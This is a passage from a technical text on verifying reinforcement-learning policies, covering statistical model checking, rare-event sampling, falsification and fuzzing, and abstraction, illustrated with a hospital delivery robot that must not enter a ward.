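Budde and colleagues surveyed the default statistical methods of the available tools. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of eight tools use a sound method for probabilities, though three of those use the wasteful Okamoto bound. When the user fixes the precision and the tool decides how many runs to draw, only two of ten do. In both cases, PRISM's simulator defaults to an unsound interval based on Student's t-distribution. A user who switches from PRISM's exact engine to its simulator should therefore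 choose the statistical method by hand.

They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for probabilities and, if the user wants a given precision, calculating the number of runs in advance from the worst case. A two-step version is also sound. It uses part of the permitted error for a rough estimate and the rest for a test whose number of runs depends on that estimate.

### Conditions on the runs

The estimate is reliable only if the runs are independent and every run has the same chance of a violation. To meet these conditions, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies from outside vendors, resets the simulator before each run, draws a new start state and new noise, and lets nothing carry over.

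Real deliveries may share conditions that a simulator would redraw for each run. Suppose the hospital's floors are wet on one day in 20, and robots drift into the ward far more often on those days. If the engineer tests on a single day, there is a 95% chance that every delivery takes place on a dry floor, whether she makes a hundred or ten thousand. Spreading the test over many days helps, but the days are then closer to independent samples than the deliveries are.

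Test runs must begin from each start state in the same proportion as runs in real use. A thousand runs from "start" are weak evidence of the risk in a hospital where staff sometimes restart the robot at "door", because the risk from "door" is 1 in 46. The engineer can include restarts in their usual proportion, or test from "door" separately and report two bounds.

Each run also has to end, or the engineer can't record its outcome. Deliveries end quickly, but a robot in continuous service could still violate the rule after the test stops. The simplest solution is to put a time limit in the property, such as one day, and make each run that long. A thousand days without a violation would then bound the risk per day at 0.0030. For properties with no time limit, Wang and colleagues look for a suitable cutoff by checking the formula and its negation together.

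Finally, the engineer should not choose the policy on the same runs that certify it. Suppose she trains 20 networks, each with a violation probability of 0.003, tests each on 1,000 deliveries, and keeps one that had no violations. Each network has a 5% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. D'Argenio and colleagues require a higher confidence for each policy when they evaluate many at once. With 20 networks and a total error probability of 5%, each network is allowed 0.25%, which roughly doubles the number of violation-free runs it needs. Selecting a network on one set of runs and certifying it on a fresh set often takes fewer runs overall.

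The same caution applies to testing one policy under many conditions. GS and colleagues run each policy across a grid of sensor and motor noise levels to map where it is reliable. If a policy were just below standard at every setting on a grid of 100, testing each setting at 95% confidence would falsely certify about five of them.

Retraining also ends the guarantee, but Cloete and colleagues recover part of it. If the new policy makes no action more than $\alpha$ times as probable as before, the bound grows by a factor of at most $\alpha^T$ over $T$ steps. The hospital robot has only one real choice, so doubling the probability of "short" at most doubles its bound. For long runs, the factor becomes too large for the bound to be useful. With $\alpha = 1.01$, it is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000.

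### When violations are rare

When violations are rare, most runs in ordinary sampling contain no violation. To estimate the hospital's violation probability of 1 in 4,600 with a standard error of a tenth of its value, an engineer needs about 460,000 runs, of which about 100 enter the ward. Importance sampling and splitting can both reduce the number of runs needed.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous choices more common and then corrects for the change. In the simulator, the engineer makes the robot choose "short" half the time instead of once in a hundred, and counts each violation by that route as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a violation. The average is still 1/4,600, but reaching the same standard error now takes about 9,100 runs.

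The engineer has to know the original value of every probability she changes. She can read the policy's action probabilities from the network's output. To make the robot drift from the door into the ward more often, she would also need the environment's transition probabilities, which sampling was meant to make unnecessary.

She also needs some idea of where violations come from. Suppose a side door leads from the bypass to the ward, and she makes the robot choose "short" every time because that route seems more dangerous. Her estimate will look precise but leave out any violations through the side door. If she chooses "short" half the time, a violation by the long way can occur, but it counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The results are no longer only 0 or 1, so the Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply. A Hoeffding bound has to allow for results from 0 to 1.98, which makes it weaker than the bound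 from ordinary sampling. If a graph search has ruled out violations by the long way, the maximum drops to 0.02, and 9,100 runs typically give an upper bound of about 0.0005.

Splitting keeps the original probabilities and divides the path to a violation into stages. In a first batch of 10,000 simulated deliveries, about 100 reach the door. The engineer then starts 10,000 runs at the door, and about 217 enter the ward. The estimated probability of a violation is the product of the two fractions, 0.01 × 0.0217, or about 0.000217. If she calculates an upper bound for each fraction at 97.5% confidence, the product of the bounds, about 0.0003, is an upper bound on the probability of a violation at 95% confidence.

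Splitting requires a simulator that can save a state and restart from it, and a measure of how close a run is to a violation. In a detailed simulator, robots arrive at the door at different speeds and angles, so the second batch of runs has to start from the states that the first batch reached. Splitting helps little when a violation happens in a single unlikely step from an ordinary state, because there is no intermediate stage to restart from.

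### Sampling runs of a neural policy

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) extended statistical model checking to neural policies. The model checker simulates a Markov decision process and, whenever the agent has a choice, sends the current state to the network and follows the action it returns. It never analyzes the network's weights or builds the Markov chain that the policy induces.

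The test case in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) was Racetrack, a grid game in which a car has to reach the finish without hitting a wall. Nine actions adjust the car's velocity, and each fails to take effect with probability 0.2. The neural networks that chose the actions had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For every square on three tracks, the statistical model checker estimated the probability of a crash to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, using runs of at most 10,000 steps.

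On the smallest track, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1. On the other two, they exceeded 0.5 over large areas, even though the networks tested had the highest returns in training. On one track, extending training from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes raised the average return slightly, but the probability of reaching the finish from near the start fell below 0.25. The learning curve averages over the whole track, so it did not show this drop.

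The estimates are good evidence about those networks because the differences are much larger than 0.01. The same precision would be too coarse for the hospital's limit of 0.001.

Gros and colleagues also enlarged one track until its model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per square barely increased, but computing time per square rose in proportion to the track's size because longer tracks made the runs longer. The number of runs depended more on the quality of the policy than on the size of the track. Networks that almost always crashed or almost always finished needed few runs, and those in between needed the most. Covering every square still took a lot of computation, with the scaling study using about 158,000 hours of processing.

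Simulation has the greatest advantage over exact checking when the policy samples its actions, because the induced chain can then be as large as the whole environment model. A simulator draws only one action at each step, so its memory use doesn't grow with the chain.

In recent work, GS and colleagues certify a policy only if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is below the client's limit. They count a run as a failure if the agent breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task. With their example limit of 0.05, 59 runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence, about a fiftieth of the number the hospital's limit requires.

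*RECREG* (2026) uses sampling inside a shield to decide whether an action is safe enough to allow. Its formula for the number of simulated paths is Hoeffding's in another notation, so estimating a risk within 0.01 at 95% confidence again takes 18,445 paths. The paths come from a model the agent has learned, so the analysis has to add the error in that model to the sampling error, and simulating more paths reduces only the sampling error.

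In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026), a controller for drones, vehicles and robot arms proposes a sequence of movements, and a filter replaces any proposal that breaks a constraint or scores too poorly on the control objective. The paper proves that the constraints hold if the model of the system is exact, but it uses Hoeffding bounds for performance measures, such as the expected share of proposals that the filter accepts. The observed share was 97.2% to 99.1% in the experiments. With a thousand test runs, the bound is about 4 percentage points below the observed share, which matters little when that share is near 98%.

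Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* that simulation-based methods often need large samples to reach high confidence. The hospital's numbers support this. They instead learn a model of the environment, use held-out data to put error margins around its predictions, and check whether the agent stays safe within those margins. The resulting guarantee is also probabilistic, and it holds only up to a chosen number of steps.

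### Testing without a written model

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that deep statistical model checking treats the policy as a black box but still requires a formal, executable model of the environment. This requirement comes from the tool rather than the statistics, because the Clopper-Pearson bound uses only the number of runs and the number of violations. The formula is the same whether the runs took place in a model, a commercial simulator or a real corridor.

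Testing in a corridor is slow and can cause real violations. The hospital's fleet takes 15 days to make 2,995 deliveries. The 7,752-run test in the table would include between one and two intrusions on average, so the hospital should conduct the test outside an empty ward, or have someone stop the robot at the threshold and count each stop as an entry.

In return, the hospital needs no table of transition probabilities, no abstraction of the robot's position and no access to the policy's neural network. It can test a robot whose policy has memory, or one that a vendor supplies sealed. The result also covers features of the building that nobody thought to model. For example, if there is a side door between the bypass and the ward, the count includes deliveries that go through it.

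## Searching for a run that violates the requirement

The hospital robot enters the ward on only one in 4,600 deliveries, so ordinary test runs seldom show how a violation happens. Falsification is a search for a run that violates the requirement. The tester picks start states, disturbances or random outcomes that seem likely to cause a violation, runs the policy, and uses the result to decide what to try next.

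A single run in which the robot enters the ward refutes the claim that it never does, provided the policy and its environment could actually produce that run. A search that finds no such run doesn't prove the claim unless the search was exhaustive, as a graph search over a finite model is. A non-exhaustive search doesn't give a confidence bound either, because the tester didn't sample runs according to how likely they are to occur.

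Refuting a limit on probability usually takes more than one run, because the tester needs violating runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. For the hospital robot, the run (start, door, ward) has probability 0.0002, and (start, door, door, ward) has probability 0.000016. Together they refute a limit of 0.00021, though neither would do so alone. No collection of runs could refute the hospital's limit of 0.001, because all the violating runs together have a probability of about 0.000217.

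*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) distinguishes between finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

### The parts of a search

A search needs inputs that the tester can change, a score for how close each run came to a violation, and an optimizer that uses the scores to choose the next inputs. The inputs may be the start state, disturbances such as sensor noise, or the random draws themselves. The optimizer can range from hill climbing to reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also includes deciding when to stop in the process, which is the hardest decision when a search has found nothing.

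Suppose the tester controls every random draw in the hospital model, including the policy's choice of action, and scores each state by its number of steps from the ward. "Door" is one step away and "bypass" has no path to the ward, so the search picks "short" and then the drift into the ward. Its first run is therefore start, door, ward. Even without the score, a search that gave every possible outcome an equal chance would reach the ward in one run out of four.

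That run accounts for 92% of the violation probability, and the rest comes from runs with at least one extra step at the door.

The search is slower if the tester controls only the environment, because the policy chooses "short" once in a hundred runs and she has to wait for it. If she also controls the policy's random draws, she has to restrict them to outcomes that have a positive probability. Under greedy execution, for example, the policy never chooses "short", so a run that forces it doesn't show that the policy violates the requirement.

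### Scoring a run with temporal logic

Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, each basic statement compares a function of the state with a threshold, and operators such as "always" apply to a stated time interval. Every formula also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. The usual rules are short:

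- "$\mu$ is at least $c$" scores $\mu - c$.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in the interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Let $d(t)$ be the robot's distance in meters from the ward's threshold. The rule that it stay at least half a meter away for 60 seconds has the score

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 60} \big(d(t) - 0.5\big).$$

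A run in which the robot's closest approach is 1.2 meters scores 0.7, a closest approach of 0.6 meters scores 0.1, and one of 0.2 meters scores −0.3. A negative score means the run violates the rule. The optimizer simulates a run, computes its score, changes the inputs, and repeats until a score falls below zero or the budget runs out.

If each run takes a lot of time or resources, the optimizer can work on a learned approximation of the system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) combines runs computed on such an approximation with experiments on the system itself. Only an experiment on the system can refute a claim about it, since the approximation may be wrong.

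The score also depends on the units. Suppose the robot must stay half a meter away or move slower than 0.2 meters per second. The score for "or" is the larger of the two margins. Measuring distance in centimeters makes the distance margin 100 times larger, so it dominates whenever it is positive. The score's sign, and therefore the verdict, stays the same, but the optimizer may search in a different direction.

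### Looking for the most likely failure

A search that may choose any disturbance can return a far-fetched failure, such as ten wheel slips in a row. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

$$\max_{e_1,\dots,e_T}\ \prod_{k=1}^{T} P(e_k \mid s_{k-1}) \quad \text{such that } s_T \in E.$$

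Here $E$ is the set of failure states, $s_k$ is the state after step $k$, and $e_k$ is the environment's action in that step, such as a wheel slip or a pedestrian's movement.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) solves this by reinforcement learning, so one learner is trained to make another fail:

1. The solver picks an environment action.
2. The simulator carries it out and lets the tested system respond.
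3. The simulator returns the probability of that action and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The solver receives a reward based on both, and adjusts its choices.

The reward at each step is usually the logarithm of the probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. In the hospital example, the run from start to door to ward scores −8.5 and the run with one failed attempt to move scores −11.0, so the solver ranks the shorter run higher. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard version, in which a run that ends without a failure also loses points equal to its distance from a failure.

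*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to look for the most likely near mid-air collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures with a higher probability of occurring than Monte Carlo tree search did, and found them more efficiently. Monte Carlo tree search is an older method that builds a tree of possible runs.

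Designers can't easily dismiss the most likely failure as unrealistic, but other failures may matter too. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. Suppose one in 10,000 trips by the long way ends in the ward through a side door. That route has a probability of about 0.0001, half that of the route "start, door, ward", so a search for the most likely failure would not report it.

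### Fuzzing the start states

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a program feeds another program large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. For a policy, the input is usually the start state. Pang and colleagues introduced a well-known fuzzer for policies, MDPFuzz, in 2022. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe how it works:

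1. It draws start states at random, runs the policy from each, and puts them in a pool.
2. It measures each state's sensitivity, which is how much the total reward changes after a small change to the state.
3. It picks a state from the pool, favoring sensitive ones, alters it slightly, and runs the policy again.
4. If the policy fails, it records the new state. Otherwise it adds the state to the pool if the run earned less reward than the run from the original state, or if the run passed through unfamiliar situations.
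5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Using reward in step 4 is a problem for ethical requirements. Under the earlier reward, which has no penalty for the ward, a robot earns 9 points if it reaches the pharmacy by passing the ward door and 7 if it takes the bypass. A fuzzer that keeps low-reward runs would therefore favor the safe trips by the bypass. The tester should replace the reward with a score based on the requirement.

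### Comparing a hard case with an easier one

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two runs, so it can be used when nobody can say what the correct outcome of a test would be. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives an example from image recognition. It is hard to define a cat completely, but a rotated image of a cat still shows a cat.

One useful relation is that a policy that solves a hard case should also solve an easier one. The tester runs the policy from a start state and, if it succeeds, makes the start easier and runs it again. A failure in the easier case counts as a bug. Eniser and colleagues published this method in 2022. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Gimitest* to a policy that balances a pole on a cart. They made cases easier by starting the pole closer to vertical, and found over 100 bugs. However, a policy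 that satisfies every relation may still be unsafe.

The method suits some ethical requirements because it doesn't need a graded score. If the robot waits outside when a patient doesn't answer, it should also wait when she says no. If it stays out of one patient's room, it should stay out of another's when the cases differ only in the patients' ethnicity. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) notes that testers have used relations like these to reveal biases in software and AI systems. When a policy samples its actions, two runs may differ by chance, so the tester has to fix the random draws or compare rates over many runs.

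Another approach compares the policy's reward with that of a second agent, but this can mislead when the requirement is ethical. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the second agent on the records of earlier tests and reports a bug wherever that agent earns more reward than the policy. It found an average of 2,518 bugs per environment. In the hospital, an agent that always cut past the ward door would earn more on average than a robot that took the long way, so the comparison would report the safer choice as a bug.

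### Does guided search beat random testing?

Guided search has usually found more failures than random testing, but some of the more elaborate forms of guidance have found fewer. Mazouni and Gotlieb compared three methods on seven tasks with 5,000 tests each: random testing, MDPFuzz, and a simpler fuzzer that leaves out MDPFuzz's calculation of how unfamiliar each run is. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six tasks.

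The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many failures as the full MDPFuzz. It found 175% more on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance task, and 33% more on CARLA, a driving simulator. The calculation meant to guide MDPFuzz therefore brought no benefit, and it more than doubled the running time on most tasks.

On the seventh task, landing a spacecraft, all three methods did equally well. Failures were by far the hardest to find on this task, since the policy failed from only about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starts and saw that the failures were clustered, so a guided search should have had an advantage. One task can't settle the matter, but the result suggests that guided search may not help when violations are rare. The hospital robot's violations are rarer still, since 0.5% is 23 times its violation probability.

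*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) gave each method 12 hours instead of a fixed number of tests, and repeated every experiment five times. The tasks were to rock a car out of a valley (MountainCar), walk a two-legged robot over rough ground (BipedalWalker), and drive a simulated car through a city (CARLA). The table gives the average number of distinct failures. The version of MDPFuzz used here was updated after the replication.

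| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks. It spends no time on guidance, so it can run more tests. On BipedalWalker it ran about 445,000 tests, compared with 359,000 for MDPFuzz, but a smaller share of them failed (1.8% against 3.3%). Guidance helped more on CARLA, where each run is slow and there are many more ways to set up a scene. But the CARLA figures for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz varied greatly between repetitions, so their lead there is uncertain.

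A large failure count may also come from one failure repeated with small variations. Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA failures by behavior and found two groups among those from MDPFuzz and about six among those from random testing. The variety of failures matters a great deal for repairing the policy, though a single failure is enough to refute a "never" claim.

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results for guiding the search. Its program uses the agent's training log to learn a model of how the agent and its environment behave. It then predicts how each proposed test would unfold, and runs only the 50 most promising in the real simulator. The best versions found on average 14.5 new failures on a parking task, 21.5 on a walking humanoid and 12.2 on a driving task called DonkeyCar. Random testing found fewer than one on parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four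 on the humanoid. The DonkeyCar comparison is puzzling because 12.8% of the logged tests failed when the researchers repeated them, and at that rate 50 random tests would produce about six failures.

Xu and colleagues also identify two ways such studies can exaggerate their success. The first is stale labels. A training log records how the agent performed at the time, and the agent may have changed since, so a logged violation is evidence about the policy in use only if that policy produces it too. When they repeated the logged tests with the final agent, the outcome differed in 91 of 4,547 parking tests, 845 of 10,658 humanoid tests and 518 of 5,162 DonkeyCar tests. The parking failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

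The other problem is that many searches start from known failures and find them again. In one DonkeyCar experiment, a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them exactly repeated failures in the log. Counting the repeats would have made it look like the best method in the study, although it found an average of only 3.8 new failures per run.

Gross and colleagues found that on the spacecraft task, evolutionary search and fuzzing concentrated on particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed more of the overall pattern. This is another reason to keep random testing alongside the other two, though they don't report counts that could be used to rank the three methods.

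### When a requirement gives no distance

A score such as the distance to a wall tells the optimizer whether it is getting closer to a violation. Consent is either present or absent, so it gives no such signal. Suppose the rule is that the robot must always be outside the ward or have the patient's consent. Let $d$ be the distance to the ward, negative inside it, and let $c$ be 1 with consent and −1 without. The robustness score is then

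$$\rho = \min_t \max\big(d(t), c(t)\big).$$

If the patient hasn't consented, a robot that waits 0.3 meters from the ward scores 0.3, so the score can guide the search toward runs in which the robot gets closer. But suppose the robot sometimes mistakes a cough for a "yes". If the robot waits in the same place, a run in which it almost accepts a cough scores 0.3, and so does a run in which the patient is silent, so the scores can't guide the search toward runs with coughs.

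Adaptive stress testing has the same difficulty. The reward in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) includes a constant penalty for runs that don't fail and an optional extra term to distinguish among them. Without the extra term, the rewards for these runs differ only by how probable the runs are, so the solver may settle on the most probable, ordinary ones.

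Sometimes the tester can measure how close a run came to a violation instead of relying only on a yes-or-no label. If the robot's speech recognizer accepts a "yes" at a confidence of 0.8, a cough that reaches 0.7 is closer to a violation than one that reaches 0.2. For a rule about order, the tester can measure how long after the patient's agreement the robot enters. Both measurements are substitutes for the requirement, so the tester should use them to guide the search and use the original formula to decide whether a run is a violation.

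If no graded quantity is available, people who know the ward can suggest circumstances to test. A nurse might mention a sleeping patient, a visitor who holds the door open, or a patient who answers in another language. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, few enough for the tester to try them all.

### Checking that a failure is real

A search can find failures caused by mistakes in the simulator or the test program, as well as by weaknesses in the policy. Mazouni and Gotlieb found one such mistake in the original MDPFuzz code for a task in which several agents navigate together. The pool stored the final state of each run instead of its starting state, so later tests could begin after the agents had already failed.

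To guard against impossible scenes, Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a separately trained policy completes the same test. This is a sensible way to check whether the tested policy is at fault, but it can be too strict for an ethical prohibition. If builders close the bypass, every robot has to pass the ward door, and the comparison robot may drift into the ward too. The filter would then discard the violation, even though the patient would still have a robot in her room. The hospital needs to know whether the situation could arise in its own corridors.

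The tester should first replay the run with the same start and the same random draws, to check that the policy in use produces it. This isn't always possible. In CARLA, for instance, other vehicles choose their direction at intersections at random, and Mazouni and Gotlieb know of no way to control this completely. The tester should then check each disturbance against what can physically happen, such as how far the wheels can slip in one step. Finally, staff can re-enact the run beside an empty ward.

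### Repairing the policy and checking it again

The usual fix is to train the policy further on the failures. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) includes the search in the training of a ship's policy. It measures compliance in encounters where the traffic rules apply, so a ship can't score well by avoiding all traffic.

Kang and colleagues tested how well such repairs work and found that none came close to eliminating failures. They retrained the BipedalWalker policy on failures found by each method, then ran the same method for another 12 hours. With QDFuzz, the number of failures fell from 2,418 to 1,414, the largest relative improvement. With MDPFuzz it fell from 8,952 to 7,203, and with CureFuzz it stayed at 804.

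Some repairs also made the policy worse elsewhere. Random testing found 4,399 failures before the policy was retrained on CureFuzz's failures and 6,502 afterward. Retraining on failures from random testing raised the policy's overall failure rate from 1.6% to 2.6%. A repaired policy therefore needs to be searched again with a different method from the one that found the failures used in retraining. Lee offers a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would help find problems introduced by the repair.

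The violating run shows what to change in the hospital robot. Suppose further training reduces the probability of "short" from 0.01 to 0.001. The probability of the run start, door, ward then falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002, but the run can still happen, so a search that controls the random draws will find it again immediately. If the hospital instead removes "short" from the robot's options, no path in the model leads to the ward, and an exact check of the new system can confirm this.

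## When a result about a simplified model carries over

An exact check of the five-state hospital model can show that no path leads to the ward, but the real building has far more than five states. Whether a result about such an abstraction also holds for the building depends on how the two are related, and someone has to establish that relation separately. The table shows what follows from comparing the abstraction's violation probability with a limit.

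| Relation to the real system | Abstraction meets the limit | Abstraction exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | the system meets it | the system exceeds it |
| Over-approximation | the system meets it | the system may still meet it |
| Proven error of at most b | the system meets it if the margin is at least b | the system exceeds it if the margin is at least b |
| No proven relation | nothing follows | nothing follows |

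### Merging states that behave alike

Suppose a more detailed model splits "bypass" into an east and a west corridor. From either one, the robot reaches the pharmacy in the next step with probability 0.95. Otherwise, a robot in the west corridor stays there, while a robot in the east corridor stays with probability 0.03 and drifts into the west corridor with probability 0.02. An engineer can merge the two corridors without changing any result, because the total probability of staying in the bypass is 0.05 from either corridor.

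The general condition is called probabilistic bisimulation. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, define it as a grouping of states in which any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group have

- the same labels, so that a forbidden state never shares a group with a permitted one;
- the same probability of moving into each group $T$ under each action $a$, so that $P(s_1,a,T) = P(s_2,a,T)$.

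Two states that meet the first two conditions satisfy the same PCTL formulas, so a checker can use the smaller model in place of the larger one. For questions about reward, the two states must also have the same reward for each action.

This definition covers every action, including those the trained policy never takes. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) calls the result pessimistic and also defines bisimulation for a single fixed policy. Verification needs the fixed-policy version, which allows some extra merges and rules out others. Suppose the building is the same by day and by night, but the network receives the time as an input and chooses "short" with probability 0.01 by day and 0.2 by night. Based on the environment alone, the day and night versions of "start" could be merged, but the robot's violation probability is 1 in 4,600 by day and 1 in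 230 by night, so merging them would hide the higher risk.

Exact equivalence is also easily broken by small differences. If the robot reaches the pharmacy with probability 0.95 from one corridor and 0.9499 from the other, the two corridors are no longer bisimilar, although the difference hardly matters. In a detailed model of a real building, few states match exactly.

### Keeping every possible behavior

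An over-approximation allows everything the system can do, and possibly more. Suppose the engineer merges "door" and "bypass" into one state called "corridor". The two behave differently, so the new model lets the robot follow either the door's probabilities or the bypass's at each step in "corridor". The checker then computes the maximum violation probability over all these choices. This maximum is 1/46, which occurs when the robot always follows the door's probabilities.

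The robot's real violation probability can't be higher, because the model includes the robot's real behavior among its choices. If the hospital's limit were 0.03, the small model would be enough to show that the policy complies. If the limit were 0.001, the small model would raise a false alarm, since the true probability is 1 in 4,600. The usual response is refinement, which means splitting the abstract state and checking again. Here a single split restores the original model and removes the alarm.

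An over-approximation can support a "never" claim too. If no path in it leads to a forbidden state, no path in the system does. This requires the engineer to label an abstract state as forbidden if it contains even one forbidden state.

### Probabilities known only within a range

The hospital may not know the exact transition probabilities. Suppose measurements show only that the chance of drifting from the door into the ward is between 0.01 and 0.04 per step. The original model also left out any transition from the bypass into the ward, but staff suspect that a robot can slip in that way, with a probability between 0 and 0.001. An interval model records these ranges instead of single numbers.

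Let $d$ be the chance of slipping into the ward from "door" and $b$ the chance from "bypass". The chances of staying put remain 0.08 and 0.05, and the chance of reaching the pharmacy makes up the rest. The violation probability under sampled execution is then

$$0.01 \times \frac{d}{0.92} + 0.99 \times \frac{b}{0.95}.$$

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from "door" | 0.0109 | 0.0435 |
| Risk from "bypass" | 0 | 0.00105 |
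| Risk from "start" | 1 in 9,200 | about 1 in 677 |

The limit of 1 in 1,000 lies inside this range, so the policy may or may not comply. Under greedy execution, the violation probability was exactly 0 in the original model, but it could now be as high as 1 in 950.

The calculation also shows that measuring $b$ more precisely would help more than measuring $d$. A slip from the bypass is at most a fortieth as likely as the worst slip from the door, but it accounts for about 70% of the highest risk because the robot takes the bypass in 99 deliveries out of 100. Even if the hospital proved that $d$ is only 0.01, the upper bound would still be 0.00115. If it showed that $b$ is at most 0.0005, the upper bound would fall to 0.00096 and the policy would pass. Observing 5,990 steps at the bypass without a slip would establish this at 95% confidence, and the verdict would then hold at the same confidence.

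For larger models, a checker uses robust value iteration, which works like ordinary value iteration except that in each state it picks the probabilities within the allowed ranges that make a violation most likely. It picks them separately for each state, so if the two slip probabilities can't both take their worst values at once, perhaps because cleaners never wet both floors on the same day, the upper bound is still valid but higher than necessary.

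### When every step may be slightly wrong

Sometimes an engineer knows only that the model is close to the system. The usual measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If the model's distribution over next states is within $e$ of the true one in every state, then the probability of any event within $H$ steps is off by at most

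$$H \times e.$$

To see why, imagine running the model and the system side by side from the same state. We can link their random draws so that, whenever they are in the same state, both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-e$. The chance that their states ever differ within $H$ steps is then at most $H \times e$. If their states match throughout, either both enter the ward or neither does, so their violation probabilities differ by at most $H \times e$.

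With $e = 0.0001$ and $H = 50$, the error can be as large as 0.005. That is 23 times the violation probability the hospital wants to know, and five times its limit, even though each step is accurate to one part in 10,000.

But a hospital delivery rarely takes 50 steps. The average is about 2.05, and error stops accumulating when a run ends. Repeating the argument with the average number of steps gives an error of at most 0.0002, so the true violation probability is at most about 0.0004 and the policy meets its limit. An engineer who gets a useless result from $H \times e$ should therefore try a bound that accounts for the length of runs.

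*RECREG* uses the $H \times e$ bound to decide how accurate its shield's learned model must be. The safety proof requires every estimated distribution to be within $\varepsilon'/H$ of the true one, where $\varepsilon'$ is the total error allowed. The number of times the agent must try each action in each state is proportional to $(H/\varepsilon')^2$. For an error of 0.0005 over 50 steps, this factor alone is 10 billion, while the hospital's whole fleet makes 73,000 deliveries a year. A guarantee about rare events can therefore require a very large amount of data, although the formula covers the worst case and an easy environment may need far less.

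An error bound above zero can't support a "never" claim. The robot might be unable to reach the ward from the bypass in the model but slip into it from there once in 10,000 steps in the real building, and the model's transition probabilities could still be within 0.0001 of the real ones.

### Clusters with no proven relation

An engineer can also group states that look similar and estimate the transition probabilities between groups from logged runs. Suppose a clustering program merges "door" and "bypass" into one group, "corridor", because both are stretches of corridor. This model averages their transition probabilities, weighted by how often the robot was in each place, whereas the over-approximation kept both sets. The chance of moving from "corridor" to the ward is then about 0.0002 per step.

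For deliveries from "start", the model gives the correct violation probability, about 1 in 4,600, because the logs come from the same policy and start state. But it gives the same probability when staff restart the robot at the door, although the true probability is then 1 in 46. If the logs came from greedy execution, they would contain no visits to the door, and the model would give a violation probability of zero for any policy. Exact model checking can't detect these mistakes because it solves the averaged model correctly.

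### Why checking single decisions is not enough

When the robot's position is continuous, there are infinitely many states, so a checker can't query the network in each one. It can instead run a step-wise check over a whole region of inputs at once, and the policy fails the check if any input in the region produces an unsafe output.

Exact solvers such as Marabou search for such an input. This problem is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. Other tools, such as α,β-CROWN, carry ranges of values through the network layer by layer to obtain a set that contains every possible output, which is also an over-approximation. If the set contains no unsafe output, the region is safe. Otherwise, the tool may split the region and try again. In the tests on reinforcement learning policies that Marzari and colleagues report, tools of this kind scaled better than exact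 solvers as the number of checks grew.

Even a perfect step-wise result covers only one decision. Suppose a check shows that, from anywhere in a corridor, the network's next action moves the robot at most 2 centimeters closer to the ward. The robot could still move half a meter closer in 25 steps. The first action may also take the robot outside the corridor, and the engineer has not checked the network's decisions there.

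Single-step checks establish safety over a whole run if they cover a closed region, which is a set of states that no step leaves. The region must also contain the start and no forbidden state. In the original hospital model, the states "start", "bypass" and "pharmacy" form such a region under greedy execution. No such region exists under sampled execution, because any closed region containing "start" must also contain "door" and therefore the forbidden ward.

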